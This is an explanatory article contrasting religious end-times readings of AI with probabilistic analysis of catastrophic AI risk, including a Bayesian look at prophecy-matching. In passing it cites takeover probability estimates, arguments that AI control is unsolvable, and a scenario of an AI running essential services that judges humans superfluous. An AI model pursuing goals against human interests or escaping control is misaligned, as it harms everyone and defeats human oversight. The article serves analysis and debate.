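# Fatalist and end-times views of AI, and how they differ from the analysis of catastrophic risk

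## What fatalist, end-times and risk-based views of AI each claim

Fatalist views of artificial intelligence (AI) hold that very powerful AI systems are coming, that they will cause disaster, and that nothing people do can change this. End-times views treat the disaster as part of a larger story, usually a religious one, in which the present age ends and another begins. Risk analysts try to work out how likely an AI catastrophe is, how it could happen, and how much particular measures would reduce the risk. The three approaches share some vocabulary, and one speaker may draw on all of them, so their claims are easy to confuse.

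In November 2026 Kirill, Patriarch of Moscow and head of the Russian Orthodox Church, told the World Russian People's Council that the fulfilment of the prophecies of the Apocalypse (the Bible's Book of Revelation) "seems closer than ever", according to TASS's English report, *Fulfillment of Apocalypse prophecies seems near amid AI development*. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% if strong international cooperation provides about ten years for safety work, and at 75% if almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. In the intermediate plans, the US government secures one to three years, a leading company uses a lead of a few months for safety work, or a small team inside a company does what it can with little computing power.

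Kirill's sentence gives no date, probability or condition. Greenblatt's numbers are conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome if something else happens or if people do something. They are also one man's judgement. Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and according to Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he came second of 413 entries in forecasting AI developments in 2025. That is a good record, but one year of AI forecasts is weak evidence that he can judge how likely takeover is, because there are no past cases to check such forecasts against.

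### Four claims that often travel together

The full fatalist view bundles four claims:

1. Arrival: someone will build advanced AI.
2. Catastrophe: once it exists, the result will be disaster.
3. Destiny: prophecy foretold this outcome, or the course of history has it built in.
4. Fatalism: nothing anyone does will change the outcome.

The strength of the arrival claim depends on what is expected to arrive. Much of the debate concerns superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* describes this as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks through any interface a remote worker has, and running as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100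 times human speed. Someone who says "it's coming" may mean powerful AI, superintelligence, or just a better chatbot.

The meaning of "catastrophe" varies just as much. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that writers on both sides used "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as near-synonyms, and proposed keeping "existential risk" mainly for the risk of human extinction. A wider definition also covers a permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. This wider definition suits Greenblatt's figures better, since an AI takeover could leave people alive but powerless.

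Swoboda and colleagues also separate two possible routes to extinction. In the first, people cause it, by accident or on purpose, for instance with a pathogen that an AI system helped them design. In the second, an AI system pursues goals that clash with human interests. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend, and most of the argument about superintelligence is about the lack of it, called misalignment.

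Some people accept some of these claims but not others. Amodei calls humanity's passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable", though he is unsure when powerful AI will arrive. He denies that misalignment is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles", and thinks humanity's odds are good if it acts decisively and carefully. He calls the opposite attitude "doomerism", a mostly critical label for the belief that AI catastrophe is certain or nearly so. Kirill asserts something close to destiny, but he is not a fatalist. Vedomosti's *Патриарх Кирилл увидел в развитии ИИ приближение апокалипсиса* (2026) reports him as saying that human will and morality, which he believes only faith preserves, could keep AI under control.

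The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy comes close to claiming that catastrophe is certain, without relying on prophecy. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, reconstruct his reasoning from an interview on the Lex Fridman podcast. He argues that guaranteeing permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to have zero bugs for a hundred years or more. Nobody has managed anything like it, and an existential failure allows no second try. He concludes that the control problem is effectively unsolvable in the long run. His premises show that nobody can guarantee safety, which is weaker than showing that disaster is certain. Even someone who fully accepts his conclusion could think that deciding not to build such an AI would save everyone.

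On the same podcast, the AI researcher Yann LeCun also expected capable AI but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that people will have AI assistants at least as smart as any attacking system, and that these assistants will block AI-driven persuasion the way a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also argued that new techniques will spread too fast for any one actor to keep a decisive lead.

Koçak and colleagues collected 209 such conclusions about existential risk from the podcast's guests and used an ensemble of language models to extract the premises behind them. They then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from different speakers. In 82% of the 9,182 pairs, one person could not consistently hold both conclusions. The disagreements came mainly from forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. Values played a small part, and LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both treat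 human extinction as unacceptable. One podcast's guests are a narrow sample, and the models often had to supply premises that speakers left implicit. Still, the finding is about what one would expect if arrival and catastrophe are ordinary claims about the world, which people can revise in light of evidence. Destiny is harder to classify, because a person who believes in it on the authority of scripture did not infer it from a capability trend and need not doubt it if the trend changes.

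### Fatalism, stated exactly

Fatalism is the view that an outcome will be the same whatever anyone does. Let C stand for catastrophe, and let a and b be any two courses of action open to people, such as signing a treaty and racing ahead without one. A fatalist about AI holds that, for every such pair,

P(C given a) = P(C given b)

where P(C given a) is the probability of catastrophe if people do a. The equation leaves the size of the probability open. Someone who puts catastrophe at 95%, and thinks a treaty would cut that to 20%, is no fatalist. Someone at 20% who thinks nothing can move the figure is one.

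| | Action can change the probability | Action cannot change the probability |
|---|---|---|
| **High probability** | 95% overall, 20% with a treaty: not a fatalist | 95% with or without a treaty: a fatalist |
| **Low probability** | 20% overall, 5% with a treaty: not a fatalist | 20% with or without a treaty: a fatalist |

A person's p(doom), their stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, determines their row in this table but not their column. Two people who both answer "95%" may disagree about whether a treaty is worth pursuing.

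Some arithmetic shows what the non-fatalist at 95% has to believe. Her overall figure is an average over the worlds where governments sign the treaty and the worlds where they don't. Let q be the chance that they sign. Then

0.95 = q × 0.20 + (1 − q) × P(C without a treaty)

If catastrophe is certain without a treaty, q is 0.0625, and if it is less than certain, q is smaller. So she must think that governments have at most about a 6% chance of signing. She is pessimistic because she thinks governments will almost certainly not adopt a remedy that would work, while the fatalist at 95% doubts that the remedy would work.

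A forecast of catastrophe implies fatalism only if the probability is 100%, because catastrophe is then certain under every action that has any chance of being taken. A forecast of 99% is still consistent with a treaty that would cut the risk to 20%, as long as the treaty has no more than a one-in-eighty chance of coming about.

Fatalism is a claim about what actions bring about, so P(C given a) has to mean the probability of C if people were to do a, with everything outside their control left as it is. A correlation between a and C is not enough. For example, governments might sign a treaty only in worlds where the danger had already turned out to be manageable, and then treaties and survival would go together even if treaties did nothing. Greenblatt's percentages raise the same problem. His plans differ in political will as well as in safety work, and a world with more political will may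 be safer for other reasons too. Those reasons could account for some of the difference between 75% and 7%, in which case the difference overestimates what the safety work itself achieves.

Fatalism in the strict sense covers everybody's actions, not just one person's. A schoolteacher may reasonably think that nothing she does will measurably shift the odds, but still believe that governments or AI companies could shift them a great deal. Greenblatt, for one, gives company staff and leadership a critical role, and would put most effort into the plans that depend on them.

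### The basic formula

An advanced AI system cannot cause a catastrophe before it exists. Hence the formula behind most estimates:

P(catastrophe) = P(AI arrives) × P(catastrophe given arrival)

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave humanity a one in six chance of losing its long-term future this century, from all causes. The 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* opens with that number, and he gave The Generalist roughly the same one in 2025. He put the risk from unaligned AI alone at about one in ten, starting from roughly a one in two chance that AI able to outperform humans at almost every task would arrive this century. Dividing 0.10 by 0.50 gives a one in five chance of catastrophe if such AI arrives. A reader who accepts that one in five but now thinks arrival is nearly certain would put the risk from AI at about 20%,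 double Ord's figure, without being any more pessimistic about what AI would do.

A product of two probabilities is never larger than either of them, so anyone who puts the overall probability of AI catastrophe at 95% must put at least 95% on advanced AI arriving and at least 95% on it causing a catastrophe if it does. They need an argument for each estimate.

Actions can work on either factor. A ban on training the largest systems would bear on arrival, and alignment research would bear on what happens afterwards. With the action written in, the formula becomes

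P(C given a) = P(arrival given a) × P(C given arrival and a)

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops along a path fixed by physics and economics, largely regardless of human choice. For a determinist about AI, P(arrival given a) is the same, or nearly so, for every a. This is not yet fatalism, because the other factor can still vary with a, and Amodei's position has roughly this form. A fatalist has to hold that both factors are fixed (or that every gain in one is exactly offset by a loss in the other, which nobody seems to argue). Destiny is not a term in the formula, though someone might give it as a reason for thinking that the probabilities are high or that they will not change.

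The formula needs a date for "arrives", since arrival by 2030 and arrival by 2100 have different probabilities. It also covers only catastrophes that follow the arrival of superintelligence, but a group could use a weaker AI system to design a pathogen before then. Anyone who counts such a case as an AI catastrophe has to either add a second term, P(no arrival) × P(catastrophe given no arrival), or define "arrival" broadly enough to include the weaker system.

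### Apocalypse and extinction

Eschatology, apocalyptic writing and millennialism all describe something that comes after the end. Eschatology is teaching about the end of the world or of the present age, and what follows. Apocalyptic writing (from the Greek for "unveiling") claims to reveal a coming end of the present order, usually with a struggle between good and evil and a new age afterwards. Millennialism is belief in a coming transformed age, which may or may not take a catastrophe to reach.

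Extinction is a different and much younger idea. In *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction*, Moynihan (2020), a historian of ideas, finds no ancient myth in which the physical universe continues without humans or the world ends without a moral lesson. Plato wrote of cataclysms that wiped out earlier humanities, but as part of a cycle that always brought humanity back. Medieval theologians such as William of Ockham could imagine a world without human minds, but were sure God would never make one. When astronomers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries accepted that planets could perish, most people assumed that the universe was full of other inhabited worlds that would make up for the loss.

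The modern idea of human extinction developed gradually. In 1773 Joseph Lalande calculated the chance that a comet would strike the Earth. By the 1790s naturalists agreed that species had died out in the distant past. In Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), a pandemic wipes out humanity while the rest of nature continues. Nuclear weapons later made extinction a matter of policy. In 1965 I. J. Good speculated about a machine that could improve itself and far surpass human intelligence, and in 2002 Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk".

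An apocalypse gives history a meaning, and value survives it in an afterlife, in God or in a renewed creation, whereas extinction only ends history. Moynihan concludes that people can take full responsibility for the future only once they see that nothing else in the universe will preserve what they value. In his book *X-Risk* he denies that existential risk is a secular version of religious apocalypse. This is persuasive as a history of the idea, but the distinction is less clear than he suggests. Lucretius described a world that perishes and is remade by time, with no judgment on anybody, so his account differs from extinction more because the world returns than because its end has a meaning. The history of an idea also doesn't settle how people use it today, and someone could hold a modern forecast of extinction in an apocalyptic spirit.

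A believer may also expect the end of the world without considering it a catastrophe. In November 2024, speaking about nuclear war, Kirill told the same council that Christians do not fear the end of the world because they are waiting for Christ, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Patriarch Kirill dismisses nuclear fears* (2024). When he spoke about AI two years later, he treated the approach of the end as a danger that people of faith might still hold off.

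## How sacred prophecies are applied to AI

The full fatalist view makes four claims, and the claim of destiny is the one most often based on scripture. No biblical writer mentions computers, so interpreters have to supply the link between the text and AI. They usually choose a passage, match its details to a current technology, and take the match as a sign that the end is near.

### From a verse to a sign

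Revelation 13:14–15 is the passage interpreters most often apply to AI. In Revelation, a beast with seven heads and ten horns rises from the sea. Many Christians identify it with the Antichrist, an enemy of God who holds power until Jesus defeats him. A second beast, the false prophet, persuades people to make an image of the first and then gives the image breath. The image speaks and has those who refuse to worship it killed.

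Greg Laurie, an American pastor with a very large following, quotes these verses in *Is AI the Antichrist?* (2026) and compares the image to robots and AI. He writes that the scene was hard to fathom not long ago, and that advances in technology make it seem less far-fetched. He expects the Antichrist to be a real man, not an AI system, but calls a role for AI in the end times "very possible".

Only part of the passage fits, though. AI systems can speak, and a generous reader might count that as breath. But nobody has built them as the image of a ruler who survived a sword wound, and nobody kills people for refusing to worship them. Laurie's comparison only makes the passage easier to read literally, since a computer can now produce the talking image that once seemed to require a miracle. This makes the scene more believable, but gives no reason to expect it soon.

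An unsigned blog post, American Faith & Freedom's *Beware of Artificial Intelligence in the Church*, matches more of the chapter to AI. In Revelation 13:3 the beast recovers from a fatal wound, which the post interprets as a false resurrection that deceives the nations. It notes that AI can already make people in videos appear to say things they never said. It also asks whether the image of the beast might be a supercomputer that monitors all human and economic activity. The chapter mentions neither a computer nor monitoring, so the post adds features to the passage as well as matching existing ones.

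Revelation also describes a mark on the right hand or forehead, which people need in order to buy or sell. According to the Universal Life Church, an American organisation best known for ordaining ministers online, some Christians see advanced AI as a forerunner of this mark. The prophecy fits AI only loosely, because a government that controlled payments could shut people out of the economy without AI.

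Daniel 12:4 is even vaguer. Daniel must seal his book until the time of the end, when many people will go here and there to increase knowledge. Some readers take this growth of knowledge to mean AI. American Faith & Freedom rejects this, arguing that the Hebrew describes people searching during the final tribulation, probably for the truth of Daniel's own book. It is sensible to read an old text for what its writer meant, but doing so would also count against the supercomputer interpretation.

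The table lists some other inventions that would fit each passage about as well.

| Passage | What it describes | The match with AI | What else would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revelation 13:14–15 | An image that speaks | Chatbots, robots | Radio, film, television |
| Revelation 13:16–17 | A mark needed to buy or sell | AI control of payments | Ration cards, barcodes, credit cards |
| Daniel 12:4 | People going here and there, and more knowledge | Rapid progress in AI | Printing, railways, the internet |

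The interpreter's last step is to add a date, since matching a technology to a verse does not establish when the prophecy will be fulfilled. Jimmy Evans, a Texas pastor who hosts a podcast about the end times, did this when he said that the commercial launch of AI in 2023 was "announcing the arrival of the Antichrist", according to The Western Journal's *Artificial Intelligence, the Antichrist and the End Times*.

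### Who connects AI with the end times

Philip Anthony Mitchell, an influential pastor in Atlanta, told his audience that AI would have a central role in the end times. Mike Signorelli, another American pastor, considers AI integral to how the world gets to the Antichrist. The Brazilian newspaper Correio Braziliense, which reports both statements, adds that these preachers accept that people can use AI for good but fear that the Antichrist will use it to draw worship away from God.

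Joseph Hutchinson, a 74-year-old Baptist pastor in South Carolina, preached on AI and Revelation because his congregation of about 150 kept asking him about it. He told the Wall Street Journal, in an October 2026 column republished by Mint, that he was hearing more anxiety about AI than about anything else in roughly 50 years of preaching, including wars and the economy.

Noreen Herzfeld, a theologian at Saint John's School of Theology and Seminary in Minnesota who studies AI, told Correio Braziliense that talk of the end times thrives when society changes fast. She said it lets people feel that their stress is part of God's plan rather than random. She thinks that warnings from Silicon Valley of a 10% or 15% chance that AI will destroy everyone add to a sense of lost control. This plausibly explains the belief's appeal, but it isn't evidence for or against the belief.

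N.T. Wright, a New Testament scholar and former bishop of Durham, calls the identity of the Antichrist "a very American question". In The Christian Post's *NT Wright warns of AI dangers* (2026), he connects the question with dispensationalism, a Protestant way of reading the Bible that divides history into periods. Its followers usually expect the events of Revelation to happen literally. He says Britain has almost none of it. He is probably right about the average churchgoer, but there are prominent exceptions on his side of the Atlantic.

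John Lennox, a mathematician and Christian writer from Northern Ireland, wrote in The Times that some predictions of an AI takeover "scarily parallel Biblical prophecy", according to Evangelicals Now's *AI ‘scarily parallels Biblical prophecy’* (2025). His example is the totalitarian scenario in *Life 3.0*, a book by the physicist Max Tegmark. Lennox argues that people who take scientists' warnings about AI seriously should also take seriously biblical predictions that "become more realistic by the day".

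The English novelist Paul Kingsnorth, a critic of modernity, told the New York Times podcast *Interesting Times* in November 2025 that the steady progress of the technological system would bring forth beings like the Antichrist, meaning a false prophet who imitates the Second Coming. The Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg includes his prediction in its translation of a New York Times essay. Kingsnorth relies less than the preachers do on a single talking image. His argument is about the direction of technology as a whole, so the failure of one AI product would hardly weaken it.

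Kirill began his speech of November 2026 by saying that the people developing neural networks were already warning about losing control, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. In a fuller version of what came next, published by the Russian news site Life.ru, he said others fear that an AI system in charge of all essential services, with an army of robots, might decide that people are superfluous. His remark about the prophecies followed directly. Most of his warning therefore came from a forecast he borrowed from AI researchers, and he used the Book of Revelation to give it a religious meaning.

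He also warned that people might treat AI as a "modern oracle" and stop questioning its answers, according to the Albanian news site Albeu, which drew on the Washington Post. This is close to Laurie's second argument. Laurie points out that "antichrist" can mean "instead of Christ" as well as "against Christ", and applies the word to people who turn to a machine for wisdom and companionship. Neither warning depends on a timetable for the end of the world, since people could rely too heavily on chatbots whether or not the end is near.

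Kirill had connected AI with the Antichrist before. According to Vedomosti, he told the Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, in 2025 that the Antichrist would gain power only with society's support, and that nobody yet knew what part AI might play. He has also seen the end approaching for other reasons. In an earlier sermon, covered in The Moscow Times' *Head of Russian Orthodox Church Warns of the ‘End of History’*, he said that the apocalypse was already "visible to the naked eye" and warned against stirring up human passions. He said society could unite to keep out of the abyss.

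### One text, opposite policies

Peter Thiel, a technology investor and right-wing political activist, reads the same prophecies in the opposite way. On *Interesting Times* in June 2025, five months before Kingsnorth, he predicted that a figure might soon appear who promises safety and rescue from rapid technological change. According to Vesti.bg's summary, Thiel sees this figure as the Antichrist because he turns people away from the deliverance that technology could bring. Thiel connects the danger with a global totalitarian state, and he would see a worldwide authority set up to stop dangerous AI as a possible instance of it.

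If governments proposed an international halt to training the largest AI systems, a follower of Kingsnorth could welcome it as resistance to a false Christ, while a follower of Thiel could oppose it as the Antichrist's programme. Both could cite Revelation 13, which describes a power that deceives people and wins their worship. The chapter doesn't settle whether that power deceives people by offering a marvellous technology or by offering protection from one.

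In November 2025, the podcaster Joe Rogan suggested that Jesus might return as an artificial intelligence, and asked what could be more virgin than a computer, according to Vesti.bg. Rogan used much the same method as the preachers, though he was thinking aloud on a podcast and few theologians would take the idea seriously. He took one feature of a sacred story (a virgin birth) and found something in a computer that resembles it. Because this method can lead people to identify AI as the Antichrist, AI's opponents as the Antichrist, or AI as Christ, they can't use it to determine which of the three is right.

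People who see AI in Revelation still disagree about what to do, and their views about China, markets or the Russian state explain this disagreement better than the verse does. According to the column in Mint, Hutchinson hopes that AI will find cures for diseases, and he agrees with President Trump that the United States shouldn't slow down and let China get ahead. He says what he sees coming doesn't scare him. He is ready for the rapture, in which Christ takes believers from the earth, and worries about the people who aren't. Kirill wants strict state control of AI development, and according to Kommersant, his church proposed in October 2026 that church and state jointly regulate AI-generated content.

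### Rome, symbols and earlier Antichrists

Many Christians read Revelation as metaphor. Others think it concerns the Roman Empire's persecution of the early Church. On the Roman reading, the first beast stands for the empire or one of its emperors, and the image recalls the statues honoured in emperor worship. The original readers would have recognised the beast from their own lives, and the passage would not be a prediction about chatbots or any other later technology.

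Scholarship on such books fits this reading fairly well. An article republished in Value the Markets' *AI Apocalypse?* explains that ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses encouraged people in times of hardship or persecution. In it, Domenico Agostini, who studies ancient apocalyptic literature at the University of Naples L'Orientale, says that the word "apocalypse" had no negative sense in the ancient world. A promise that God would soon bring down their persecutors would have helped Christians under Roman rule much more than a description of twenty-first-century software.

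This doesn't refute the preachers, because a believer may hold that a prophecy has two fulfilments, one in the writer's time and one at the end, or that God put more into the text than its human author understood. But the interpreter still has to show that the prophecy refers to AI, and earlier interpreters have been confident about many other candidates.

Jeffrey Pugh, a professor at Elon University, told Correio Braziliense that his grandmother believed Franklin Roosevelt was the Antichrist. Roosevelt became president in 1933, during the Great Depression, and many Americans thought his New Deal was revolutionary. In the 1970s, *The Late Great Planet Earth*, a popular book by the evangelical writer Hal Lindsey, explicitly tied biblical prophecies to the geopolitics of the day. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union and communism were most often identified as the Antichrist, and after the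 attacks of September 11, 2001, some Christians thought it was Islam. Pugh concludes that people project the fears of each age onto these stories, and he calls it irrational to map current events onto a biblical narrative.

Roosevelt died in 1945 and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, without the tribulation and the return of Christ that were supposed to follow. "Irrational" may still be too strong, because a person can make a reasonable guess and be wrong. The trouble is that the failures taught so little. When one candidate dropped out, interpreters kept the method and looked for another, so the method never had to pay for its mistakes. (Predictions that name a date fail more visibly.)

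### What a match is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much a match should change someone's mind. Let E be the claim that the end times are near and will unfold as the passage describes. Let M be the observation that some current technology fits the passage. Suppose that a person begins with a 1% probability for E. Suppose also that a match is certain if E is true, which is the most favourable assumption for the interpreter. If E is false, some technology will fit the passage anyway 90% of the time. Then

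P(E given M) = (0.01 × 1) / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.90) = 0.01 / 0.901 ≈ 0.011

The match raises the probability from 1% to about 1.1%.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 generations, 10 live near the end. All 10 find a technology that fits the prophecy. So do 891 of the other 990, because 90% of them find one by chance. Of the 901 generations that see a match, 10 are right, or about 1 in 90.

What matters is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here it is 1 divided by 0.90, or about 1.11. Evidence with a ratio of exactly 1 would change nothing. The result depends heavily on how often the passage would fit something anyway:

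| Chance that some technology fits even if the end is not near | Likelihood ratio | Probability after the match, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 50% | 2 | 2.0% |
| 10% | 10 | 9.2% |
| 1% | 100 | 50% |

The 90% figure is an illustration, and nobody has measured the real one. But modest assumptions give a similar number. Suppose an interpreter considers ten inventions, and each has a 20% chance of seeming to fit a passage, independently of the others. The chance that none fits is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%, so the interpreter has about an 89% chance of finding at least one match. An interpreter who can also choose among several passages, and decide which details to take literally, is even more likely to find one.

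Very old practices can also fit the talking image. A first-century reader looking for a humanlike voice with superhuman authority could already have found one. The anthropologist Webb Keane, whom Vesti.bg cites, places chatbots in a long tradition of consulting something that seems to know more than people can. His examples include the oracle at Delphi, where a woman spoke for the god Apollo, and the I Ching, the Chinese book of divination.

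Further matches add less evidence than they might seem to, because they aren't independent. Talking machines, digital payments and the rapid growth of knowledge all owe much to progress in computing, so a person who counts them as three signs is largely counting one development three times. Even if the matches were independent, an interpreter would need 44 of them, at a ratio of 1.11 each, to get from 1% to even odds.

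People's prior beliefs affect their conclusions far more than the match between a prophecy and AI does. Someone who already gives the end times a 30% chance ends up at about 32% after seeing the match. If two people look at the same chatbot and only one comes away convinced, they almost certainly disagreed beforehand.

The same reasoning weakens Lennox's parallel. AI researchers' warnings are as credible as the evidence behind them, such as capability trends and experiments on how AI systems behave. That evidence doesn't support a prophecy just because the prophecy has a similar ending. The two stories may also be similar because Revelation helped shape the culture in which modern writers write about tyranny and superhuman powers, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources. And someone who believes the prophecy because of the researchers' forecast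 can't then use the prophecy as further evidence for the forecast.

Hutchinson says in the Mint column that the more others predict doom and despair, the more people conclude that the preacher and the Bible must have been right. But if AI executives would have issued their warnings whether or not Revelation is prophetic, those warnings are not evidence that it is.

A prophecy could pass a fair test, but an interpreter would have to write down in advance which technology the passage means, which of its features will appear, and what would count as a failure. A detailed prediction of that kind, made decades ahead and unlikely to come true by luck, would belong in the bottom row of the table, while picking out the talking image after talking machines have arrived belongs near the top.

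### If faith comes first

A believer may reply that the calculation is irrelevant to his faith. He accepts Revelation because he believes it is the word of God, not because it resembles the news, and he would go on believing it if every AI company closed tomorrow. Laurie seems to take this view when he calls the Bible "the user's manual of life" and says it contains everything people need to know about God.

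This position is consistent, and probability theory can't refute it. But anyone who takes it can no longer use the match between prophecy and AI as an argument. If faith comes first, AI gives an outsider no new reason to believe, and the believer should not treat each new model as confirmation either. Lennox can't use this reply, because his appeal to predictions that grow more realistic needs the match to count as evidence.

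The authority of the text also does not extend to every interpretation of it. A believer can be certain that Revelation 13 will come true and still not know when, or whether the image has anything to do with AI. Pugh's grandmother presumably trusted her Bible completely when she picked out Roosevelt. The 1% in the calculation can be a believer's own estimate of the chance that the events will begin in his lifetime, and the arithmetic stays the same.

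Stephen Driscoll, an Australian pastor who wrote a book on Christianity and AI, calls AI one of the most frightening technologies people have made and a "plausible candidate" for the Antichrist, according to Correio Braziliense. But he says he doesn't know who or what the Antichrist is, and he thinks the Bible has better uses than speculating about it, such as developing a theology of work and a realistic view of AI alignment.

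Driscoll is closer to fatalism when he writes about what people can do. He points to Daniel, who lived in exile under several empires and could not control the times or stop future empires, even tragic ones, but could still have hope, love people and obey God. If the lesson is that Christians can't affect what AI does to the world, it is a fatalist claim about events, though it leaves people free to live well or badly. Driscoll also says that God is in control, though not everything that happens is good.

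Denison Forum's *Is AI a tool for the Antichrist?* reaches a similar attitude with a different argument. It says that Christians should be unafraid and help other people to know Jesus, whether the present troubles pass or mark the end times. This reasoning works only for actions that are right in both cases, because people can take them without working out which case is real. But whether to support a treaty on AI, or a law that makes companies test their systems, depends a good deal on what the danger is and whether the measure would reduce it.

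### Churches that expect to shape AI

Many religious leaders who worry about AI assume that people can still decide what becomes of it. Kirill is one. He gives Russia a special responsibility to help set limits on AI by combining science with tradition and faith, as Albeu reports. Nobody can hold a country responsible for an outcome that it has no power over. His claim also serves Russian interests, which is a reason to be wary of it as theology. (The Bible has its own prophecies that work as conditional warnings, such as Jonah's to Nineveh.)

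The best-known Catholic statement is *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter on Church teaching) that Pope Leo XIV signed on May 15, 2026, and released ten days later. According to the Greek newspaper Ta Nea, it insists that AI must serve human beings and not become a means of dominating them. The newspaper contrasts this with Kirill's end-times framing.

Leo's biblical comparison is with the Tower of Babel, in the Book of Genesis, whose builders tried to reach the heavens and displeased God. In a passage that Mint quotes, he describes dehumanisation as "an ancient and ever-new temptation" that has now taken a technical form. A temptation is something that people can resist. Babel is a cautionary tale about a fault that people repeat, so it can apply to nuclear weapons, social media and AI all at once. A passage that fits every age doesn't work as a predictive sign, because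 it can't single out one.

In the United States, the National Association of Evangelicals has made the point in more political terms. It issued a policy statement on AI in October 2026, and it argues on its website that what Congress decides, or fails to decide, will shape how AI develops and how it affects communities, churches and children. It regards wise policy as one of the most important ways to honour the dignity of people made in God's image.

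Walter Kim, the association's president, had already signed a joint statement on AI with other Christian and Jewish leaders in Rome in October 2025. They wanted the technology to remain under human control, according to Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*. The statement's five principles are accuracy, transparency, privacy, security, and human dignity with the common good. The National Association of Evangelicals reports that participants reaffirmed them in Athens around the time of the encyclical. In *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI*, a Wall Street Journal article, Kim (2026) wrote, "We must shape AI before it shapes us." Lifeway's *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026), in which Southern Baptist leaders address their own ministers' use of AI, similarly says that technology isn't morally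 neutral and that people are responsible for how they develop and employ it.

These bodies don't deny that powerful AI will arrive. In the formula for catastrophic risk, their work mostly concerns what happens after it arrives, and they assume that laws and moral choices make a difference there. They offer little evidence of how large that difference is. Signing five principles doesn't show that a company could control a system more capable than its engineers. Still, the statements show that people can believe in the Bible, and even be seriously alarmed about AI, without concluding that nothing can be done.

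Wright combines human responsibility with a promise about how bad things can get. A listener in Washington, D.C., had asked him about superintelligence and the end of humanity, and wondered whether her faith was too weak. He compared her fears with those of the 1950s, when many people expected nuclear annihilation, and pointed out that the great powers agreed to prevent a nuclear war. He said that people made in God's image have to take responsibility for God's world, and that a Christian should refuse to let AI do this for them.

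The Christian Post adds that Wright believes God limits the damage that sinful humans can do to the world. If that limit rules out extinction, the probability of extinction is zero whatever anyone does. By the strict definition this is also fatalism, though the outcome is good, and someone who relied on it could neglect precautions as easily as someone who had given up hope. Wright doesn't conclude that precautions can be neglected. Great suffering could occur without extinction, and he asks Christians to pray that leaders will use the technology wisely.

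## End-times patterns in secular talk about AI

Some writers who reject the God of the Bible still describe the future of AI in ways that resemble the Book of Revelation. Robert Geraci, then a scholar of religion at Manhattan College, argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2008) that popular science books on robotics and AI merge apocalyptic religious thought with scientific research. He expanded the argument in a 2010 book of the same name. Other scholars have since looked for similar patterns in the statements of AI executives, in internet forums and in warnings of human extinction. Some critics go further and conclude that a forecast that looks like religion is probably false.

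### What Geraci compared

*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) starts from three Jewish works that most Bibles leave out (2 Baruch, 4 Ezra and 1 Enoch), the letters of Paul, and Revelation. In these texts, God will soon defeat the evil forces that make good people suffer. He will then set up a new kingdom free of evil, and people will receive glorified, angelic bodies so that they can live in it forever. This is certain to happen because it is God's plan.

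The main modern texts are *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999) by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The "singularity" is a point at which machine intelligence very rapidly overtakes human intelligence and changes society in ways nobody can predict. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, break the pattern in these books into four parts:

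1. Dualism: the world divides into mind and body, and also into machine and biology. Only the mind really matters.
2. Alienation: people learn slowly, and then they die. Moravec thought the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" was the worst thing about a person's death.
3. A new world: intelligent machines spread across the universe and turn it into an enormous thinking computer.
4. New bodies: people upload their minds into machines and so escape death.

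Moravec and Kurzweil even expect machines to bring back the dead by simulating them in enough detail. This depends on their view that a person is a pattern in a brain, so an exact copy of the pattern is the same person. Anyone who rejects that view will see the simulated dead as good imitations rather than resurrected people.

In these writings, technological progress replaces God's plan as the thing that makes a happy ending inevitable. Kurzweil begins with Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He treats it as one case of a broader "Law of Accelerating Returns", under which orderly systems, including human culture, grow exponentially. Hugo de Garis, another author in the group, suggests that the laws of physics themselves may lead to supremely intelligent machines.

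Geraci's description of these authors is convincing, and Kurzweil calls his own work a "spiritual quest". But not everyone who works on AI shares their views. In 2008, *IEEE Spectrum*, a magazine for engineers, published a special report on the singularity, and most contributors thought it was a long way off or impossible.

It is harder to show that Jewish and Christian tradition caused these hopes. Geraci's best evidence is a comparison with Japan, where Shinto priests blessed some of the first factory robots and people found robots easy to include in ordinary life. But Japan differs from the United States in many other ways, and Geraci says the comparison needs considerably more data. People also hoped for immortality without Jewish or Christian influence, as Chinese emperors did when they looked for elixirs.

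### No judge and no rescue

The table compares Revelation with Kurzweil's singularity and with the forecast that a superintelligence will kill everyone.

| | Revelation | Kurzweil's singularity | AI extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What ends the present age | God's plan | Accelerating technology | An AI system whose goals clash with human interests |
| Who judges | God | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who escapes | The righteous | People who merge with machines | Nobody |
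| What follows | A new heaven and earth | A universe full of intelligence | A universe without people |

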